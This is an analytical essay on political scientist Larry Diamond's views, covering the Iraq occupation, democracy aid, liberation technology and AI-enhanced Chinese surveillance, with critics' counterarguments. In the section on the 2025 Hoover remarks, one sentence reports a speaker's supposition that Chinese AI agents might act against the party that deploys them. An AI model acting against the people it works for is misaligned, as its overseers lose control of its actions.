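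Diamond arrived nine months after the fall of Baghdad, so he knew of the looting, the planning failures and the dissolution of the army only from others. He saw firsthand the CPA's habits, the shortage of armored cars and interpreters, and the anger at public meetings. He did not explain how he reached his figure of 300,000 troops, which is well below the half a million needed to match NATO's ratio of soldiers to population in Bosnia. His belief that a different policy would have produced a much smaller insurgency cannot be tested, because that policy was never tried.

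### Could any occupation have succeeded?

Diamond's book appeared in June 2005 with the subtitle "The American Occupation and the Bungled Effort to Bring Democracy to Iraq", which implies that a better effort might have worked. Michiko Kakutani of the *New York Times* praised its "chilling - and often scathing - detail", in a review that Small Precautions quoted in *Another disgruntled administration insider, I guess* (2005). In 2019, Musings on Iraq still valued the book as a record of how consistently the occupiers ignored Iraqis.

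In *Revisions in Need of Revising*, a study for the US Army War College, the foreign policy scholars David Hendrickson and Robert Tucker (2005) granted many of Diamond's criticisms but argued that Iraq's worst problems followed from the invasion itself. They argued that the army could not have kept the 300,000 soldiers Diamond wanted in Iraq for years, because it was already badly stretched by keeping between 108,000 and 150,000 there. Allied governments could not fill the gap because their voters opposed the war.

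Diamond had conceded much of this at UCLA. He said that to find 400,000 troops, the United States would have needed a huge international coalition or a full call-up of the reserves. Bush might not have been able to start the war on those terms. The US Army's official history, published in 2019, supports Diamond's view that commanders never had enough troops to fight Sunni insurgents and Shiite militias at once, but it does not show that more troops were available.

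Hendrickson and Tucker also doubted the other remedies:

- **Looting:** Better plans could have saved ministries and museums. But disorder would still have spread in the gap between the collapse of the state and the arrival of enough troops.
- **The army:** Iraq's soldiers had already gone home, and a recalled force might have been unreliable. When the Americans handed the city of Fallujah to a locally recruited brigade in 2004, the experiment failed.
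- **Sectarian politics:** Sunnis saw the ban on Baathists as persecution, while Shiites and Kurds saw it as justice. Softening it to calm the first group risked a revolt by the others.

They found the cancellation of local elections especially hard to defend and accepted that different policies might have led to different results. Their advice for the future was still "don't do it at all."

Diamond's best counterexample is the work of Lakhdar Brahimi, a UN envoy. By January 2004, opposition from Sistani, Iraq's most influential cleric, had wrecked the American plan for caucuses. Washington then let Brahimi mediate, and within weeks he persuaded Sistani that nobody could organize a credible election by June 30. Both sides accepted an appointed interim government and a later vote. The deadlock eased once the Americans gave up some control. Diamond thought they should have let the UN assemble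 an interim government in the summer of 2003, before the resistance had grown. Asked whether a national conference for this purpose might have failed badly, he said it could have and that he could not know.

Later events give more support to the pessimists. Diamond had hoped that bringing Sunni Arabs into politics would weaken the insurgency. They voted in large numbers in December 2005, yet the country slid into civil war within months. He could reply that the offer came two years too late. But almost everyone had voted by sect or ethnic group, as he told Metta Spencer in *Squandered Victory in Iraq* (2006). He also said that the CPA faced "structural contradictions" so severe that it was struggling against huge odds, and that its own mistakes had made things worse.

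This is close to his critics' position. The book even quotes an unnamed diplomat who called the war itself "the original sin", a remark that Barsanti noted in *Original Sin* and that Hendrickson and Tucker used to support their case. By then Diamond had called the decision to occupy Iraq at all the biggest American mistake there. The evidence supports his claim that better decisions would have reduced the damage, but it gives much less reason to think that a stable democracy was within reach in 2003. In 2006 he guessed that Iraq would need another ten to twenty years to become reasonably democratic, even in the best circumstances. Twenty years later, Iraq holds regular multiparty elections, but armed groups still operate largely outside the government's control.

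### Democracy support without invasion

In *Building Democracy After Conflict*, Diamond (2005) rejected the historian Niall Ferguson's proposal that the United States keep effective power in Iraq for decades while denying that it meant to. Ferguson was one of several writers who thought it had given up control too soon. Diamond argued that nationalism is now so strong that gratitude for liberation soon turns to anger at the liberator. He also saw a basic contradiction in using foreign rule, which is undemocratic, to create a government that answers to its people. He accepted that only troops can restore order where a state has already collapsed, but he wanted any such mission to have broad international backing, an early date for leaving, and local elections before national ones.

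Diamond also wanted foreign money to go to many local recipients. Congress approved $18.4 billion for rebuilding Iraq in November 2003, but most of it was still unspent a year later, partly because of violence and because large American firms held the main contracts. Smaller grants were more effective. With American help, a women's council won a 25% quota for women in the interim parliament, and women took more than 30% of the seats in January 2005. One of the campaigners, Salama al-Khafaji, had asked Diamond in March 2004 how women could run for office without protection. Two months later, gunmen ambushed her car and killed her son.

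Diamond's views on ordinary foreign aid predate his time in Baghdad. According to the Hoover Institution, he consulted for the US Agency for International Development (USAID) in 2002–03 and helped to write the agency's study *Foreign Aid in the National Interest*. He favors "selectivity", or giving more aid to governments that rule well. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, an American aid agency founded in 2004, applies this principle by looking for democratic government, spending on health and education, and open markets.

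Diamond's reasoning resembles his account of oil states. A government funded by oil or foreign grants, unlike one that depends on taxes, does not have to keep its taxpayers reasonably content, so unconditional aid may protect the rulers who keep a country poor. Selective aid has a drawback, since people under the worst governments often need help most. Diamond proposes supporting independent groups and media in those countries.

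In the interview with Spencer, Diamond said he opposed using force to develop democracy. He praised the National Endowment for Democracy for aiding peaceful movements in the Philippines, Chile, Poland, Serbia, Georgia and Ukraine. All six cases were successes led by strong local movements, so they cannot show how much the foreign money mattered. Diamond pointed out that Serbia, Georgia and Ukraine had left some room for opposition parties and a free press. Vladimir Putin and other rulers learned from this and began to restrict both and cut off foreign funds. Diamond did not think peaceful resistance would have removed Saddam, and he said opponents of the war had to admit this.

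He recommended student exchanges and broadcasting for closed countries. He wanted exiles to run professional stations with American money and full freedom to criticize the United States. He described Washington's earlier decision to fold its information agency into the State Department as partial "unilateral disarmament". The Trump administration went much further in 2025, when it closed USAID and put most staff at Voice of America, the government's international broadcaster, on leave.

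## From liberation technology to warnings about AI

Unlike foreign broadcasts, the internet and mobile phones let people in a closed country reply as well as receive news. In *Liberation Technology*, Diamond (2010) examined what citizens had done with these tools. He defined liberation technology as any information and communication technology "that can expand political, social, and economic freedom," but did not claim that it always would. The printing press helped make modern democracy possible, but it also strengthened centralized states and led them to censor. Victorians expected the telegraph to bring peace, but the following century was the bloodiest in history.

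Diamond founded Stanford's Program on Liberation Technology with the political philosopher Joshua Cohen and the computer scientist Terry Winograd. The program also followed uses of technology outside politics, such as sending crop prices to farmers and mapping epidemics.

### Malaysia, Iran and China in 2010

Malaysia's ruling coalition controlled the newspapers and broadcasters but left the internet fairly free. In November 1999 two journalists, Steven Gan and Premesh Chandran, used about $9,000 of their own money to start an online newspaper, *Malaysiakini*. They soon became famous for showing that an establishment paper had cropped the jailed opposition leader, Anwar Ibrahim, out of a group photograph. By July 2008 *Malaysiakini* was the country's most visited news site, with about 2.5 million visitors a month.

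In March of that year the coalition lost its two-thirds majority in parliament for the first time since independence. Diamond thought online journalism had contributed to the loss, but he found its effect hard to separate from that of a younger, better-educated electorate. He expected any transition to come mainly from a united opposition and the government's own blunders. The coalition's fall from power in 2018 fits that expectation, since it followed a corruption scandal and a former prime minister's defection to the opposition.

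Iran's Green Movement had a harsher outcome. In June 2009 the government announced that President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad had won reelection with 62% of the vote. Iranians spread reports of fraud by text message, Facebook and Twitter, and organized protests across the country. A 37-second video of a young woman, Neda Agha-Soltan, dying at a protest in Tehran spread worldwide. The government slowed the internet drastically while it searched the traffic, and tortured dissidents to get their e-mail passwords.

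Diamond admitted that digital technology "could not stop bullets and clubs", but he wrote that the internet had created the awareness and the capacity to organize that would eventually bring down autocracy in Iran. He set no date, so nobody can prove the forecast wrong, but the government has since survived much larger protests. In January 2026 it used live ammunition to put down an uprising in all 31 provinces, and the death toll may have passed 30,000, according to *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026).

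Diamond was already worried about China. He reported that the country had 50,000 internet police and that the government paid a quarter of a million people to post favorable comments. Officials were also trying to make users register under their real names. He called this control "quasi-Orwellian" and wrote that China, Belarus and Iran were sharing methods for finding and punishing dissenters.

He was hopeful about China because he thought people sent too many messages for the state to monitor, and because they were ingenious. Young bloggers mocked the official policy of "harmony" by writing about "river crabs", which sounds similar in Chinese. In 2003 a young migrant, Sun Zhigang, died after a beating in police detention, and the online outcry led the government to close more than 800 detention centers for migrants. Officials then jailed an editor whose newspaper had exposed the case.

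Diamond described a technological race between democrats and dictators, and concluded that people, organizations and governments would decide it. He wanted rich democracies to subsidize software that gets around censorship, improve encryption, and stop companies from selling advanced surveillance equipment to repressive governments. His later warnings therefore changed his emphasis more than his views.

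The next issue of the *Journal of Democracy* carried a more skeptical essay by two researchers who tracked online censorship. In *Liberation vs. Control*, Deibert and Rohozinski (2010) objected to any account of the internet as a contest between freedom and repression. They compared the internet to a "gangster-dominated version of New York", where governments, companies, activists and criminals all hold some power. They wrote that an e-mail scam may be a form of liberation for a young person in a poor country.

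They also described controls that do not depend on blocking websites. A government can threaten critics with libel suits, tolerate criminal hackers who spy on its opponents, or use an old blasphemy law to ban Facebook, as Pakistan did. Software that evades filters does not protect critics from lawsuits. Diamond had asked democracies to stand up for arrested bloggers, but most of his remedies dealt with filtering and spying.

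### The citizen score

Human censors can read only so many messages. Software that sorts posts and recognizes faces can handle far more, which weakens the protection that Diamond had seen in sheer volume. He took up this danger in an *Atlantic* article with Anna Mitchell. Mitchell and Diamond (2018), in *China's Surveillance State Should Scare Everyone*, explained how the government could turn ordinary data into control:

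1. Cameras record people in the street, while companies such as Alibaba and Tencent hold records of what they buy and post. Chinese law obliges these companies to help the state.
2. Facial recognition software matches the camera footage to photographs in a national identity database, so the police learn who was where.
3. Other software combines these records into a profile of each person and reduces it to a "citizen score".
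4. A high score brings privileges such as faster internet service. A low one might cost someone a visa or the right to board a train.

Mitchell and Diamond added that a friend's political post might lower a person's score, which would give people a reason to avoid dissidents. They expected citizens to stop criticizing the government for fear of being watched, and wrote that this was "exactly the point of the program."

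They also wrote that the score would be mandatory by 2020, but by the end of that year China had no single national score for every citizen. Instead, courts and ministries keep blacklists of people and companies that break particular rules, and some cities have run their own points schemes. The concern about travel had a basis, because courts do bar people from flights and high-speed trains for ignoring judgments against them.

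Mitchell and Diamond had treated a government plan, a private credit app and commentators' guesses as parts of one system. They acknowledged that nobody yet knew what data the score would use. Their example of a shopper who gains points for diapers and loses them for video games came from such guesses. Their account of China's surveillance cameras has held up better. They cited an estimate of 176 million, with 450 million planned by 2020. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues write in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* (2026), an article for the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), that facial recognition cameras now "blanket public spaces" there.

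A year after the *Atlantic* article, Diamond (2019) warned in *The Road to Digital Unfreedom* that advances in AI and other digital technology could fuel a "postmodern totalitarianism", with China as the most vivid example. He also criticized social media companies for a business model that invades privacy, encourages partisan echo chambers and spreads disinformation. Deibert wrote a companion essay on the trade in personal data behind social media.

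Diamond's 2019 book, *Ill Winds*, has a chapter on making the internet safe for democracy. *Democracy in Crisis* (2019), a review of the book in The New York Times, described Xi Jinping's China as a "technological despotism" with cameras everywhere.

Figueredo Rodríquez (2022), in *To free or not to free?*, argued that Diamond's essay on postmodern totalitarianism put too much weight on authoritarian states, although politicians in democracies misuse the same tools. She cited Cambridge Analytica, a firm that used psychological profiles to influence American voters in 2016. Diamond's criticism of social media companies partly answers this objection, since the largest are American. Figueredo Rodríquez also objected that he overlooked how digital tools could help public debate, and he has since promoted one such use himself.

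Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab brings people who disagree together to discuss policy. Flying them to one place is expensive, so the lab also runs online groups of ten to twenty. Diamond told Gultasli that a simple form of AI asks the questions, gives everyone a chance to speak and keeps the discussion respectful. In a 2025 interview with Herhalt, he said the lab was also holding deliberations on what to do about AI.

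### The 2025 remarks and the export of surveillance

On April 28, 2025, Diamond opened a panel discussion at the Hoover Institution with brief remarks on three subjects. Hoover published the discussion as *Digital Authoritarianism and Strategies to Promote a Democratic Digital Future* (2025).

The first was the pace of technology. Diamond suggested that AI-enhanced surveillance was developing at a different speed from more distant technologies such as quantum computing. He then turned to competition between the United States and China, saying that China was "surging into the lead" in some fields and could go further if Washington cut research funding and refused visas to foreign scientists. "There are very few things that worry me more than this right now," he told the audience.

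Finally, Diamond said that China was selling surveillance technology ever faster to less advanced countries, including some democracies. If power continued to shift away from democracies, they would have less leverage to restrain this trade and perhaps less will to help the people resisting it.

The more detailed claims about AI that day came from another speaker, Valentin Weber of the German Council on Foreign Relations, whose report Diamond recommended. Weber said Chinese security officials could already use two screens to see what about a fifth of the population, more than 200 million people, was doing. Thousands of police officers were learning to use DeepSeek, a cheap Chinese AI model, to write reports and search video. He also described Chinese plans for teams of AI agents that could identify everyone at a protest and warn the protesters' contacts to stay away from them. He thought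 such agents might act against the Communist Party's interests if the party did not understand them properly.

Christopher Walker of the National Endowment for Democracy recalled that many commentators fifteen years earlier had expected liberation technology to break down censorship. Diamond's 2010 article was more guarded, but his language about China has become much stronger, and he now calls its government "neo-totalitarian". He relies on specialists for much of what he knows about it. When Ge (2025), in *Democracy in Blue Jeans w/ Larry Diamond*, asked him to compare Xi with Donald Trump, Diamond declined to judge rumors about Xi's health because "I'm not a China scholar."

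Diamond now does much of his work on technology at Stanford through the Global Digital Policy Incubator. One of its scholars, Charles Mok, a former Hong Kong legislator, also spoke at the Hoover event. Mok had found that other governments could not easily copy China's system of internet censorship. Cambodia tried, but unlike China it did not control its telecommunications companies. Mok still agreed with Weber that governments can buy part of the system and let Chinese companies supply the missing skills. Weber gave the example of Uganda, where Huawei had trained police to get into dissidents' phones.

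Diamond has since added domestic remedies to those he listed in 2010. He told Ge that the United States should keep admitting Chinese students, with careful vetting in sensitive fields, because American science depends on them. He also wanted the country to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the app and the buyer transformed it. He told Herhalt that no child under sixteen should have a smartphone or a social media account, because both train people to be intolerant and distracted. These proposals would do little for people being watched by the Chinese police.

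### False alarms and fear

In his warning, Diamond assumes that more data and better software give a ruler more control. Anastasopoulos and Lian, who study public policy and nonviolent protest, question this. Any system that predicts who is dangerous flags people above a set threshold of suspicion. A low threshold catches more real opponents but also more innocent people, who then have a grievance. Raising it reduces these errors but misses more opponents. Since opponents are rare, even an accurate system will flag mostly innocent people.

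Suppose a city of 1,000,000 people includes 1,000 protest organizers. The police have a system that flags 90% of the organizers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organizers | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Everyone else | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |

The police now have 10,890 names. Only about one in twelve belongs to an organizer, and another 100 organizers are not on the list. If the police arrest everybody on it, they make enemies of nearly 10,000 innocent people and their families. If they check each name first, they lose much of the speed that made the system attractive.

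Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far in concluding that no amount of computing power can change this arithmetic. A more accurate system that wrongly flagged only 0.01% of everyone else would list about 100 innocent people along with the 900 organizers. Even the original list would be valuable to the police, because the people on it are more likely to be organizers than someone picked at random from the city, whose chance is only one in a thousand. AI could also do much of the work of checking the names.

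Their other arguments depend less on the quality of the software. People who know the state is watching for certain words or routes will change them, so a system trained on last year's behavior misreads this year's. Local officials also manipulate the data. In 2022, depositors in Henan Province wanted to protest because they could not withdraw their savings. Officials reportedly stopped them from traveling by turning their Covid health codes red, the color that meant quarantine.

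Later that year, crowds in several Chinese cities held up blank sheets of paper to protest against lockdowns, and some criticized the party's leaders directly. The government did not prevent this, despite having one of the world's most advanced surveillance systems. Within weeks it dropped most of the restrictions. Carrozza and colleagues add that recorded incidents of dissent in China have continued to rise, citing the China Dissent Monitor, a project that tracks protests. They explain that censorship does not remove the causes of protest, such as unpaid wages, seized land and polluted water.

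This is good evidence against total control, but it does not show that surveillance has failed. Carrozza and colleagues give no figures for the increase and accept that surveillance may be preventing other protests. Nobody can count the people it deters. A strike over wages also threatens the party much less than a national opposition movement would. Carrozza and colleagues judge that the system works as the government intended in Xinjiang, where the state combines phone tracking, biometric records and AI risk scores to monitor the Uyghur minority.

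A government can also control people through fear, which does not require accurate predictions. If citizens believe that the state sees everything, a few arrests may be enough to keep the rest quiet, and a wrongful arrest can frighten the neighbors as much as a correct one. Mitchell and Diamond made fear central to their 2018 account. AI is also much better at confirming a known person's identity than at predicting who will cause trouble, so the police can wait until a protest ends and then identify some of the participants. Chinese authorities detained some of the 2022 protesters even as they lifted the lockdowns.

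Anastasopoulos and Lian call this reliance on fear the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching. They consider it fragile because frightened people hide their anger from the government, and visible mistakes such as the red codes in Henan can lead them to express it. The 2022 protests partly support this view. The protesters overcame their fear and won a change of policy, but the party stayed in power and punished some of them.

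Steven Feldstein, who also wrote for the *Journal*'s 2019 issue on digital repression, argues in *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026) that AI gives autocrats scale, speed and efficiency, but also helps activists organize and makes corruption harder to hide. This is close to Diamond's position in 2010.

Diamond's concern about exports has stronger support than his forecast of a citizen score. China built its surveillance on a dense network of neighborhood committees and local police stations that took decades to create. Carrozza and colleagues think AI may therefore matter most in countries without such a network, including hybrid regimes, where a government can now buy much of the system ready-made. Opponents in these countries also still have some room to act. Weber said an opposition senator in the Philippines had helped stop a Chinese "smart city" project by raising it in parliament.

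In Serbia, activists published a map of the Chinese surveillance cameras in Belgrade. Weber said that projects like this bring people together and draw their attention to surveillance, and pointed to recent protests against the government. Carrozza and colleagues note that once a government has connected a surveillance network to its identity records, the network is hard to remove, whoever is in power.
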